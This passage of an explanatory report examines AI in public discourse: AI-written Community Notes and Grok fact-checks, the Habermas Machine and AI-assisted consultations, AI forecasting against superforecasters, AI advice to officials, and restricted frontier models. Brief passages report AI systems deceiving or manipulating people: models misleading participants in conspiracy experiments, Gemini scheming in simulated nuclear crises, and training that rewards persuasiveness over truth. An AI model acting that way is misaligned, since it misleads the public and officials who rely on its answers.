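Human writers may be losing interest too. Indicator's *Community fact checking on X survived Elon Musk* reports that 67% of people who wrote their first note in January 2024 wrote another within four months, compared with 54% of those who started in February 2025. AI writers did not cause that fall, because they were introduced later, but volunteers may have even less reason to continue if an AI has usually written a note before they do.

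X set up Community Notes so that the company would not decide what counts as misinformation. DiResta found that six accounts run by X wrote more than 90% of AI notes in September 2026 and 55% of all visible notes. Volunteers can still reject any note, but X now largely chooses which corrections they consider. Miller and colleagues stress that their AI writer follows the same rules as everyone else's and that its code is public. However, outsiders must pay for X's data and for Grok, the AI model that X's writer uses, while X's engineers get both free. Relying so heavily on one system also risks correlated errors, since a blind spot in its models could affect half of all visible notes.

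### Corrections that raters will accept

The Community Writer is designed to write notes that raters will approve. Its engineers trained one of its models on notes that people had found helpful. Another model predicts which posts are likely to get a successful note, and several more filter out drafts that seem likely to fail.

A writer trained this way can improve its record by writing better notes or by avoiding posts on which a correct note would fail. Better notes probably explain part of its success, since raters in Li and Bakker's study described the AI's notes as more neutral and better sourced than human ones. But in the largest stream of posts that X's writer monitors, its filter discards about a quarter of those on which human volunteers got a note shown. Some of these posts had too few viewers to attract ratings, but a filter that predicts approval will also tend to drop subjects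 on which the two camps cannot agree.

Those may be the subjects where voters most need a correction. Renée DiResta, who has studied rumours over several elections, built an AI note writer for the 2026 US midterms. In *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (DiResta, 2026), she describes false claims that officials had rigged the count in the Los Angeles mayoral election. Fact-checkers quickly rejected the claims, and people and AI systems proposed notes, but no note got enough agreement to appear. A note on an AI company's safety tests could fail the same way if the project became a party issue, even if the note only pointed out who had paid for the tests.

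Raters may also approve a note that is wrong but sounds well sourced. In the conspiracy experiments, people did not notice when an AI was misleading them. Miller and colleagues judge their AI writer by the ratings its notes receive, so they cannot detect this problem. Independent fact-checkers could look for it by checking a random sample of visible AI notes.

AI can also support human writers instead of replacing them. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025) describes an experiment with more than 800 participants in which an AI argued with people about their draft notes. Those who got this feedback were more likely to write good notes. This approach would be slower than having AI write the notes, but volunteers would keep practising how to write them.

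### Asking Grok whether a post is true

Many users now reply to a post with "@grok is this true?" instead of waiting for a note, and Grok usually answers publicly within seconds. *Fact-check?* (2026) cites a count of about 1.56 million English-language requests to Grok and a rival chatbot, Perplexity, between February and September 2025. Some of these users were only mocking the person who had posted.

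Grok may be about as reliable as a single professional fact-checker. On 188 posts, its verdict matched a professional's 57.9% of the time, while the professionals matched one another 59.3% of the time. Because the professionals disagreed so often, agreement with them is a poor measure of accuracy. Many of the posts were presumably hard to judge, and a quick, confident answer about such a post can hide real uncertainty.

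Chatbots and notes mostly cover different posts. *Asking Grok* (2026) found that volunteers or AI writers had written a note on only 4.9% of 69,157 posts that users had asked Grok about. Grok therefore covers many posts that have no note, but no human has to approve its answers, and they often reach only a small audience because they appear among the replies. *Fact-Checking Comments Precede Community Notes to Misleading Posts on X* (2025) found that 99.3% of posts that eventually got a note had already received a corrective reply within two hours. Speed alone is not enough, because readers could easily miss those replies, whereas a note appears directly under the post. X now uses questions to Grok to help choose posts for its AI note writers, so a user's question can lead to a note that is shown to everyone who views the post.

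## AI as a mediator in public deliberation

Community Notes selects corrections that people from opposing camps find helpful. The Habermas Machine, an experimental system from Google DeepMind, is designed to write a statement of opinion that a divided group can accept. In experiments, it brought small groups somewhat closer to agreement. There is no good evidence yet that it or any similar tool leaves people better informed or leads to better decisions. Governments have started to use AI for the simpler job of summarising what thousands of people tell them.

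### How the Habermas Machine works

The system takes its name from the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people who discuss a question under ideal conditions will come to agree. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, describe how it handles a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. The participants, usually five, never talk to one another. Each spends five minutes privately writing a short paragraph that gives an opinion and reasons for it. Then:

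1. A language model reads the paragraphs and drafts 16 possible group statements.
2. A smaller model predicts how each person would rank the 16, based on what that person wrote.
3. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings and picks a winner.
4. The system repeats these steps to produce a few winners. The participants rank them, and the same voting rule picks one.
5. Each participant privately criticises that statement, and the system uses the criticism to write new versions. The participants rank these too, then choose between the best original and the best revision.

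The voting rule, the Schulze method, compares draft statements two at a time, which stops similar drafts from splitting the vote. Suppose three of the five people want to lower the voting age. There are four drafts: three are for lowering it, in slightly different words, and the fourth is for keeping it at 18. If each person voted only for their favourite, the three supporters might each pick a different draft, and the fourth would win with two votes. In paired comparisons, each of the three similar drafts beats the fourth by three votes to two, so one of them wins.

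The researchers trained both models on earlier groups' ratings and rankings of statements. Tests that removed parts of the system showed that the simulated election contributed most to how strongly people endorsed the results.

### Agreement in small groups

In all, 5,734 adults in the UK took part, most of them through a crowdsourcing website. To compare the system with people, Tessler and colleagues formed 75 groups of six and randomly made one member of each the mediator. These mediators received training and a bonus for each statement the group liked best, but they were not professionals. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the human's 56% of the time. Outside raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but no better at summarising the opinions fairly or including the minority's view. A professional mediator might have done better than these participants,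 but would not have produced a statement within seconds, as the machine did.

The researchers measured agreement by subtracting the share of the group on the minority side of an issue from the share on the majority side, so a group split four to one scored 60 points. The average score was about eight points higher after the sessions. In a group of five, one person joining the majority adds 40 points, so the gain is equivalent to one person switching sides in every five discussions. In 75 separate groups, people read and rated one another's opinions without a mediator, and agreement did not change.

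However, when a group preferred the human mediator's statement, its members converged by a similar amount. A fair written compromise may have this effect whether an AI or a person writes it.

To measure how much weight the statements gave to minority views, the researchers used another program to place each statement on a scale from disagreement to agreement. Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average, and the first statements gave their views a weight of 29%. After the round of criticism, that weight rose to 36%. But participants' own opinions more often moved toward the majority. In groups that started out divided, the majority grew in 29–32% of discussions and the minority in 20–26%.

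The researchers also tried the system in a virtual citizens' assembly. In such assemblies, randomly chosen people normally hear from experts and then discuss a public issue. The Sortition Foundation, a non-profit that helps to run them, recruited 200 people representative of the UK population. They met online for an hour a week over three weeks in 2023 and discussed nine questions. Agreement within groups rose again, and on five of the questions there was some evidence that opinion shifted in the same direction across groups. Support for reducing the number of people in prison, for example, rose from 60% to 75%, but views on Brexit did not change. The assembly had no expert testimony or fact-finding, so the trial covered only the discussion part of the usual format.

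A later experiment, *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026), had groups of three discuss how to divide money among charities in a five-minute live chat. The 879 participants' choices determined where $7,200 went. In the main comparison, with 225 groups, an AI that summarised the discussion or asked probing questions did not significantly raise agreement. This result is compatible with the Habermas Machine's, because most groups agreed so closely without the AI that there was little room to improve, and because the AI joined a conversation between people, whereas the Habermas Machine carries messages between people who never meet. The two results suggest that adding a chatbot to a meeting will not reproduce the earlier gains.

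### Consultations with thousands of people

Real consultations mostly use AI to process what people write. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Artificial intelligence can strengthen citizen participation* (2026) describes a study, carried out with the OECD, of 50 cases in 22 countries. The most common uses were analysing contributions, answering questions through chatbots and translating.

One of the largest took place in Warren County, Kentucky, whose population is expected to grow from about 150,000 to 233,000 by 2050. For a month in early 2025, residents could post short ideas for the future of the Bowling Green area on the website Polis and vote on one another's. According to BG 2050's *BG2050 Strategic Plan* (2026), nearly 8,000 residents, or about 5% of the county, contributed some 4,000 ideas and more than a million votes. The average participant voted on roughly 130 ideas, or 3% of the total,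 and could not have known what the whole county thought. Sensemaker, an AI tool from Google's Jigsaw unit, sorted the results into 12 topics and 70 subtopics. Lukensmeyer (2026), in *Democracy in Practice*, praises it for picking up local detail, such as residents' wish not to turn into another Nashville.

Local leaders used the results. Eight volunteer groups reviewed them alongside their own ideas, and the organisers condensed the groups' recommendations into nine priorities, which they presented to the county's governing body in April 2026. The Warren County Planning Commission's *Summer 2026 Newsletter* (2026) calls the resulting document the basis for a new comprehensive plan. But the priorities are broad. The first is to tell a consistent story about the region, and another is to consider health in all policies. It is hard to tell which priorities came from residents' votes and which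 from the leaders, and too early to know what the county will do differently.

The UK government's Consult tool works on ordinary written responses. Government Technology's *AI tool helping to save taxpayers' money* reports that Consult sorted more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry into themes in about two hours, for around £240. Policy experts then used the themes to develop the review's recommendations. Consult's sorting agreed with at least one of two expert groups 83% of the time, while the two groups agreed with each other 55% of the time. These figures are not directly comparable, because matching either of two groups is easier than matching one in particular.

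In a Scottish consultation on cosmetic procedures, reviewers changed Consult's choice of themes for 40% of responses, but this hardly affected which themes were most common, according to *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking*. That is reassuring if officials want to know what most people care about, but it matters less if they want to find the one engineer among 50,000 respondents who has noticed a serious flaw in the plan. This is a best-shot task, and a ranking of common themes may make that response hard to find.

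### Agreeing more, knowing more and deciding better

These three outcomes are distinct, though easily confused. Suppose five neighbours are discussing whether to allow new houses on a field, and they all come to support the idea without any of them knowing that the field floods. They would agree more but know no more than before, and their decision would be worse.

| | Do people agree more? | Do people know more? | Are decisions better? |
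|---|---|---|---|
| Habermas Machine | Yes, by about eight points | Participants often said so, but the evidence is only their own reports | Not tested |
| AI in live discussions about charities | No clear gain | Not tested | Not tested, and there was no correct answer to compare with |
| Bowling Green | The votes showed where people agreed, but not whether agreement grew | Officials learned what participants wanted | Too early to tell |
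| Consult | Not its purpose | Officials got an overview faster and more cheaply | Not tested |

AI mediation has experimental support only for increasing agreement, and only in small groups using the Habermas Machine. Researchers could fairly easily test whether it also improves knowledge by asking people about the facts before and after a discussion. Luettgau and colleagues used similar before-and-after questions in their trial of chatbots and search engines. Effects on the quality of decisions are harder to test because few public questions have an answer that anyone can check later.

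Officials who follow a public recommendation might have done the same without it. After the Los Angeles wildfires of January 2025, more than 900 people used Engaged California, a state website, to discuss the recovery and weigh 19 policy options. In a Miami Herald opinion piece, the organisers credit the resulting plan with shaping decisions to put utilities underground and set standards for fire-resistant rebuilding, which are both fairly obvious responses to a wildfire.

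The Habermas Machine could also keep useful knowledge from spreading. If one of the five neighbours knows about the floods, the others will learn about them only if the group statement mentions them. The system picks the statement it predicts people will endorse, so it may leave out an unwelcome fact, although the person who raised it can ask for it to be restored in the round of criticism. The system may also include a false claim that someone states confidently, because it does not check facts. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, suggest adding an AI assistant that informs people before they write their opinions. They acknowledge that the assistant could also manipulate people, as the experiments on persuasive chatbots suggest.

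### Hidden disagreement and steering

A summary that leaves out minority positions can make a divided public look united. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested 18 models and found that their summaries tended to do this. For the study, 3,000 Americans wrote opinions on ten public questions, and 4,500 others judged AI summaries of those opinions against their own views. A program trained to imitate these judges then scored the 18 models. It imitated them only moderately well, so the ranking of individual models is less certain than the general pattern.

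An AI mediator can also change what a group decides without anyone intending it. In the charity experiment, the Global Fund for Women received 5.5 percentage points less when the AI asked probing questions than with no AI, and 3.8 points less when it summarised. Since three charities shared each budget, 5.5 points is about a sixth of an average share. Parisi and colleagues think this happened because the AI repeated the splits that participants suggested, which gave unusual suggestions extra weight. The participants noticed no problem, and many liked the AI because they felt it included everyone. However, the transcripts show that participation was as unequal as before.

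Tessler and colleagues tested whether the machine steered participants in their virtual assembly. They found no significant link between the slant of its statements and the direction in which people's views shifted. The estimate suggested a small effect, however, so the test makes a large bias unlikely but cannot rule out a modest one.

Other critics object to making agreement the goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises an argument by Volpe that Habermas himself never wanted discussion to aim at consensus, and another by Oleart and Palomo Hernández that such tools take the politics out of political questions. For example, a landlord and a tenant who disagree about rent control may have a conflict of interest that better wording will not remove.

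The designers reply in their 2026 paper that common ground need not mean consensus. A good statement could say that the group agrees on one point and disagrees on another, and people remain free to reject it. They point out that the voting rule is open to inspection, and that organisers could change it to give minorities more weight. Participants could also see how the system had predicted their rankings and correct its mistakes. These safeguards are sensible, but most are proposals. A statement that spells out a disagreement must still win the vote, and people may prefer one that glosses over it.

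The problem could get worse with larger groups. Tessler and colleagues accept that a system seeking approval from thousands of people might produce short, bland statements. For 1,000 residents, they suggest forming 100 tables of ten, finding common ground at each table, and then combining the tables' statements ten at a time until one remains. Anyone could inspect the statements at every stage. But suppose 100 residents share an unusual view and sit one to a table. If each table's statement leaves out its only dissenter, the view disappears in the first round, even though a tenth of the residents hold it. Checking the later statements would not reveal the loss, so someone would have to go back to the original opinions. Reboot Democracy's *Democracy's Compression Problem* calls for this kind of link from a summary back to what people wrote, along with a way for them to contest the summary.

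### Who asks the question and who uses the answer

These projects resemble the broad strategy because many people take part, but a few control them. In Warren County, the head of the county government gathered about 100 community leaders to plan for growth, and then Jigsaw approached him with its tool, according to PBS. Residents could suggest whatever they liked, which gave them more influence than fixed questions would have. Leaders still chose the subject and interpreted the suggestions.

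Much of the benefit therefore goes to officials, who get a clearer picture of what the public wants. A government can use that picture to change its plans, or to find the most acceptable wording for a plan it has already chosen. Participants would struggle to tell which it was doing, since they see only a small part of what others wrote. Language can restrict their view further. On Engaged California, people could comment in their own language but could not read comments in other languages, a problem that AI translation could ease.

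AI mediation may also make the people who take part less representative. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study in which people were less willing to join a discussion if AI would help run it, especially if they were already sceptical of AI. An AI-mediated consultation could therefore under-represent the people most likely to question its methods.

Officials can give up some of their control. In Fort Collins, Colorado, the city council asked 20 randomly selected residents what to do with the site of a demolished stadium. The residents met in person for 30 hours and heard from experts before recommending a mixture of uses. When a rival group collected enough signatures to put its own plan on the ballot, the council added the residents' plan, which Lukensmeyer reports voters backed. A council could also put a statement that an AI helped write on the ballot. Opponents would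 then have a strong reason to find out what the statement left out, and voters could reject it.

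## Forecasts and advice for decision-makers

Forecasts are easier to check than most advice that AI gives to officials. A council, for example, may never find out that its summary of public opinion was poor. But if an AI system gives a treaty a 70% chance of surviving the year, the outcome will be clear by January, and after a few hundred such forecasts anyone can calculate how accurate the system is. This makes forecasting the clearest test of the strategy of giving strong help to a few people. The best AI systems now forecast about as well as the best people. There is much less evidence that AI helps officials make better decisions, and nobody has a good way to check its advice on ethics or the distant future.

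### How to score a forecast

In the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed that respected experts on the cold war often disagreed about what would happen next, and he began collecting predictions that could be checked against later events. Harford (2026) recounts in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that the specialists did barely better than chance. Tetlock later found a small group who did much better and called them superforecasters. They tend to split a problem into parts, start with how often similar things have happened before, and then adjust their estimate.

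The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecasts and what happened:

$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(f_i-o_i)^2$$

Here *N* is the number of forecasts, *f<sub>i</sub>* is the probability that the forecaster gave, and *o<sub>i</sub>* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) gives a recent example. On the day before the election, superforecasters gave the Democrat Josh Turek a 52% chance of winning in Iowa, while prices on the betting site Polymarket implied 43%. Turek won, so the scores were:

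- Superforecasters: (0.52 − 1)² = 0.23
- Polymarket: (0.43 − 1)² = 0.32

Someone who always answers 50% gets a Brier score of 0.25. One result is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill, because events that a good forecaster gives an 80% chance should still fail to happen one time in five. That forecaster would average 0.16 on such questions but might score close to zero on very easy ones. Two Brier scores are therefore comparable only if the questions were equally hard.

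### Forecasting with an AI assistant

Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Augmented Predictions*, tested whether an AI assistant makes ordinary people better forecasters. In November 2023, 991 online participants predicted six quantities for the end of December, such as the exchange rate between the dollar and the rouble. The researchers randomly assigned each person one of three assistants to consult. One was GPT-4 Turbo, then among the strongest models, told to reason like a superforecaster. Another was the same model told to be overconfident and ignore how often similar events had happened. The control group had an older, weaker model that would not make predictions.

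People's average error was 24% lower with the good assistant than in the control group, and 28% lower with the deliberately poor one. The difference between the two assistants could be due to chance, which is surprising because the poor one was a much worse forecaster. When the researchers asked it directly how many refugees and migrants would reach Europe by sea that month, its answer was 471% too high, compared with 20% for the good assistant. Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that discussing numbers and uncertainty may have helped people regardless of the assistant's own forecast.

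One odd question also explains part of the result. It was about Bitcoin's hash rate, a measure of the computing power behind the currency, but some people seem to have predicted Bitcoin's price in dollars instead. People with the poor assistant gave far higher numbers, which happened to be closer to the correct answer. Without that question, the good assistant reduced errors by 41% and the poor one by 29%.

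Weak and strong forecasters gained about equally, unlike the customer support agents and Kenyan entrepreneurs in earlier studies. But the researchers judged skill from a few quick questions, so they could have missed a difference.

Without the Bitcoin question, the poor assistant lowered the average person's error from 0.67 to 0.47 on the researchers' scale, but it raised the error of the group's median forecast from 0.15 to 0.28. This is probably because everyone in the group had the same biased assistant and so made similar errors. The good assistant lowered both errors, to 0.40 and 0.11. A ministry that pools its staff's forecasts could therefore do worse after giving everyone a poor tool. This finding is tentative, because the group with the poor assistant had the best median when the Bitcoin question was included.

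The study had no group without AI, so it does not show how people would have done alone. The benefits of AI help may also be temporary. Schoenegger and colleagues compare the situation to chess, where people could improve a computer's play for about ten years before computers became much stronger than people.

### AI against superforecasters

Forecasting may be approaching the same point. ForecastBench, an ongoing test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, of which Tetlock is president, uses questions about events that have not happened yet, so AI systems cannot have read the answers. In the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, the best model had a Brier score of 0.101, compared with 0.081 for superforecasters (lower is better), and the institute expected AI to catch up in late 2026. Slightly earlier than that, in July 2026, its *AI models have likely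 reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters.

The leading system, from Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones and searches for recent information. Several models then make forecasts, and another examines their reasoning and produces a final number. By October, according to Harford, the best systems scored 68.8 on ForecastBench's index, compared with 68.9 for superforecasters and 62.8 for ordinary people. Always answering 50% scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100, so even the best forecasters are closer to the score for guessing than to a perfect score.

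The forecasting website Metaculus compares AI programs, or bots, with people on the same questions, so it doesn't have to adjust for difficulty. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the average score of a team of the best bots against a team of professional forecasters. A negative score means the professionals did better.

| Tournament | Bots' score against the professionals |
|---|---|
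| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

The professionals' lead in the last two tournaments could easily be due to chance, although four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot in the summer. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.1, far worse than the team of the best ten. The additional bots were probably less accurate and less independent.

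*Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that in late August bots also held five of the top ten places in the 2026 Summer Metaculus Cup, including first. A year earlier, de Neufville had written that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters. He has since changed his mind, but he has also been working with an AI forecasting company.

Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, estimates that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are only about six months behind specialised forecasting systems. Hiring a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks, but a local newspaper or an opposition party could soon be able to afford excellent forecasts from these models. Forecasting would then no longer be mainly a way to give strong help to a few. Officials would still have an advantage if they had private information to add or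 knew which questions to ask.

### Objections to the comparison

Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the outcome, disputes that AI has caught up. Its *Not So Fast* points out that superforecasters last answered ForecastBench's questions in 2024. They worked largely alone and rarely updated their answers, whereas superforecasters normally discuss questions in teams. The Forecasting Research Institute adjusts for the difficulty of the newer questions, but accepts that the adjustment becomes less reliable over time. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

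Some AI systems may also be copying market prices. For part of the test, ForecastBench shows them the current price on a prediction market, where people bet on the event. One model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. Dominus (2026) calculates in *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous analysis, that by August, 442 forecasters had done worse than the price they were given and none had clearly beaten it. The superforecasters had not clearly beaten it either. But in a Financial Times test on US interest rate decisions, an AI system only matched the market, while Good Judgment says its forecasters have consistently beaten the market on such decisions.

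An official can look up a prediction market's price for free, so a forecasting system is most useful for questions that no market covers. AI does particularly well on such questions in ForecastBench, but a computer generates them from regular data such as share prices and conflict records. A minister is more likely to need a forecast of a one-off event that nobody is betting on.

Ministers also need to know what will happen if they choose one option over another. According to Alexander, the Forecasting Research Institute found about a year ago that AI systems did significantly worse on these conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Experts at the institute believe AI is still worse at them than the top superforecasters.

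Even a perfect conditional forecast can mislead. Suppose a minister plans to grant an AI company a permit for a project only if a confidential inspection finds no faults, which has a 50% chance. The project has a 2% chance of causing an accident if the inspection is clean and a 20% chance if it is not. A forecaster who knows all this will correctly say that if the minister grants the permit, the chance of an accident is 2%. But if the minister relies on that forecast to grant the permit without an inspection, the chance is 11%. The forecast was low only because the forecaster expected the minister to grant the permit only after a clean inspection.

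An AI system could reduce this problem by making a separate forecast for every combination of relevant facts. Ten yes-or-no facts produce 1,024 combinations, which is too many for a team of people to forecast but not for a computer. At least one company tries something similar, but Alexander knows of no studies of how well it works. Nobody can observe what would have happened if the permit had been refused, so the institute is experimenting with the strategy game Freeciv, where researchers can reload a saved game and change one decision.

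Forecasters have been especially bad at predicting AI itself. In the summer of 2026, leading forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems that year. These are a set of famous open questions in mathematics, and AI had solved one by November. One surprise does not discredit a 5% forecast, but Alexander argues that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. Some experts deny that there is a general problem. A minister considering the AI company's permit would be relying on forecasts in one of the fields where they have been least dependable.

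### Time saved and better decisions

Most officials who use AI use it for routine office work. In late 2024 the UK government gave 20,000 civil servants Microsoft's Copilot assistant, which drafts and summarises documents. These staff estimated that it saved them an average of 26 minutes a day. The Department for Business and Trade evaluated its own trial of the same assistant more closely and found no firm evidence that the time saved had made staff more productive. In observed tasks, Copilot users summarised reports faster and better than colleagues without it, but analysed spreadsheets more slowly and less accurately.

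These trials could not show whether anyone made better decisions. An official might spend the extra 26 minutes reading the evidence behind a proposal or answering more email. A summary could even make a decision worse if the official would otherwise have read the whole report and noticed a problem.

Breaking Defense (2026) reports that in a US Air Force experiment, the best of several AI tools produced tactical plans faster and with fewer errors than military professionals. The professionals may have been at a disadvantage because Air Force training does not usually cover the kind of operation in the scenario. The AI also competed with them rather than advising them. The result still suggests that AI can plan well where specialists can recognise an error.

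Decisions in an international crisis are harder to judge, because nobody knows how the other side would have responded to a different choice. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), frontier models led opposing states in simulated nuclear crises. Claude handled escalation much as skilled people do, GPT models were too optimistic, and Gemini schemed. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) adds that the models' behaviour fitted several classic theories of strategy, but the norm against using nuclear weapons did not restrain them. If models showed the same tendencies when giving advice, a government's options in a crisis might depend on which company's model it used.

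The benchmark paper also cites a study in which rewording the description of a crisis, or running the same prompt again, changed the model's decision. Officials could partly guard against this by asking the same question many times in different words. If the recommendation keeps changing, they should give it little weight. A stable recommendation could still be wrong, since the paper cites evidence that models tend to favour Western countries.

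When AI only advises, the result also depends on how people respond to it. They may accept its recommendations too readily, which researchers call automation bias, or reject good advice because it comes from a machine. Samotin (2026) notes that evidence on how armed forces use such advice remains limited, although the United States has used AI decision support in its war against Iran. *An Experimental Study of AI Decision Support and Human Judgment* (Rønning, 2026), a registered trial with people in leadership roles, will measure whether AI messages lead them to revise an answer, and how good their decisions are in two other cases. Because the messages are fixed in advance, the trial can isolate their effect, but participants will not be able to question the adviser.

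AI can also help officials think through a plan without predicting anything. *What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?* (2025) describes a simulation that researchers developed with emergency planners, in which 13,000 AI-controlled characters moved and communicated during emergencies at a large campus gathering. The simulation influenced how the planners trained volunteers and organised evacuations, but this does not show that an evacuation would go better as a result.

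Harford argues that much of the value of such exercises comes from experts and decision-makers thinking about the future together. Tetlock and two colleagues have found that taking part in forecasting tournaments tends to reduce political polarisation. A minister who gets a number from an AI system misses these benefits, and officials who stop making forecasts may gradually lose the ability to question them.

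### Advice with the facts right

Špecián (2024), in *Machine Advisors*, argues for giving AI advisers to democratic assemblies. Experts are scarce, often struggle to explain their work to outsiders, and may have careers or funding to protect. An AI adviser is available at any hour, can combine several disciplines, and lets a politician keep asking until the answer is clear. It could most help members of parliament in small countries, who may have no specialist to call.

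However, Špecián thinks accuracy is not enough. An adviser has to decide what to emphasise and how to present it, so its values affect the advice even if every sentence is true. AlgorithmWatch's *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government’s Decisions?* raises the same concern about ordinary chatbots. If an official asks a chatbot to summarise a complicated policy area, its answer will present some views as the consensus and leave others out, and the official may not notice.

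Špecián expects an assembly's debates and votes to catch many of these problems, and suggests having AI advisers argue against one another. Both safeguards would be weaker if most members had consulted the same chatbot, or if the advisers' models overlooked the same things.

### Questions that give little feedback

Developers can train a forecasting system on how its forecasts turn out, but they have no such guide for a question like whether an AI system is conscious. The easiest substitute is to ask people which answers they find helpful, but people are poor judges of whether an explanation has made a difficult idea clearer or only feels satisfying. Forethought warns that training on these judgments could reward persuasiveness over truth and lead to "epistemic misalignment", in which a powerful tool steers people away from the truth without anyone noticing. The conspiracy experiments make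 this plausible, since participants thought they had learned more from an AI that was misleading them.

A more capable adviser could make the problem worse. People can often spot a bad argument from a weak system, but a stronger system that has learned to win approval may make the same mistake convincingly. Forethought gives the example of a society that hands enormous power to digital minds that are not conscious, or mistreats ones that are. Developers could use other AI systems to judge the answers, but they would then need to stop the judges' errors from growing with each round of training.

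Some strategic questions do have answers, but the answers come too late. As Forethought observes, nobody can check a scenario about 2030 until 2030. Running the scenario hundreds of times does not help, because the same "game-master" system decides what happens in every run. If it underestimates how often safeguards fail, it repeats that mistake in all 500 runs, and a count of 450 good outcomes would be too high. Developers can test the system on past events and track which parts of a scenario come true early. But a system that correctly predicts the first six months after a permit may still be wrong about the next four years.

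A good record on short-term forecasts could make matters worse by leading officials to trust the same system on strategy. They would have good evidence that it can estimate the odds of an election result, and might reasonably but wrongly assume that it can judge equally well whether an alliance will serve the country in 20 years.

One sceptical reader, commenting on another of the organisation's articles, argued that AI was already pulling ahead, but only in fields with good feedback, such as mathematics and coding, where developers can reward correct answers automatically. Although AI systems think faster and more cheaply than people, the reader said, they had been surprisingly unhelpful in other fields. The reader could not give an AI a paper from an unfamiliar field and get a trustworthy verdict on its conclusions, had seen little improvement in this, and expected philosophy, long-term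 strategy and even economics to be left behind. Another commenter expected models' general reasoning to improve as developers made them better at monitoring their own thinking.

Recent progress in forecasting counts somewhat against the sceptic. In about two years, AI has gone from doing badly on questions about wars and elections, which require messy judgement, to matching the best human forecasters. But most of these questions have answers within months, so this success also fits the sceptic's explanation. A more informative test would be whether a system that has learned from short-term forecasts also forecasts well over several years.

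Lukas Finnveden, writing for Forethought, suggests a way to test long-range AI forecasts without waiting years for the outcomes. Developers would train a capable model only on old data and then have it forecast events that have since happened. For example, a model trained on nothing written after 2015 could make forecasts for 2020, and researchers could score them the same day. They could compare methods, such as looking for historical parallels or running simulations, and keep those that worked best over five years. A ministry could then use those methods with a current model to look five years ahead, and it would have more reason to trust the results than if the methods had been tested only on forecasts a month ahead.

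The approach has practical limits. The model would have less to learn from, and a single later document in its training data could give away the answers. Methods can also be tested against only one history. Thousands of questions about 2020 would nearly all depend on the pandemic, so a method might look bad because it missed one event. A method that works over five years may also fail over 50.

Ethical questions are harder still, because no later event will settle them. Finnveden proposes a test that could at least reveal misleading advice. People talk to an AI about a subject and then answer related questions whose answers researchers already know. If they do worse than people who never talked to it, the AI may be misleading them. But an adviser on the ethics of the permit could pass this test by getting all the facts about the project right and still give bad advice about how much risk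 to the public is acceptable.

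## The strongest models in the hands of selected researchers

An opposition party may soon get forecasts nearly as good as a minister's, but in other fields the most capable models are available only to the companies that build them and the organisations those companies approve. People with this access have settled two famous questions in mathematics and computer science and found nearly 38,000 possible flaws in software. Outsiders could check the proofs without the models. The software flaws take more work because someone has to check and repair each one, and people have repaired only a small fraction so far.

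### One model in two forms

On 9 November 2026, Anthropic released one underlying model under two names, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, at the same price. Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, so the company can offer it to everyone (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Organisations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. According to Gangwar's *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics* (2026), Mythos doesn't have those safeguards.

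The restriction therefore covers certain subjects, not the model's general ability. A laboratory that studies dangerous viruses might need Mythos, but Fable should give much the same help to a historian, or to a regulator's engineers who want to analyse the safety tests of an AI company applying for a permit. The engineers' bigger disadvantage is that the company has models it has not released. Before the November release, for example, Anthropic's new models had solved two open problems in the physics of black holes. They had also spent 30 hours rewriting the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in a form that a computer can check.

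The public may now have to wait longer for new models. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) sets out what Anthropic, the company Dario Amodei runs, is doing to slow down. In a passage quoted in CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026), Amodei writes that the company recently paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers, programs that try to detect dangerous requests, were not yet good enough for more capable models. The pause covers only general release, so Anthropic's staff can still use models that the public cannot. But the company restricted its staff's use of one frontier model while it continued testing and improved its monitoring.

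### Two results from internal models

In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that the mathematician Paul Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The corners of a square with one-unit sides form four such pairs, and squashing the square into a diamond whose short diagonal is also one unit makes five. Erdős believed that for large numbers of points, the number of pairs could grow only slightly faster than the number of points, but the model proved that some arrangements have substantially more pairs than this allows. The Decoder (2026) reports in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* that nine outside mathematicians verified the proof.

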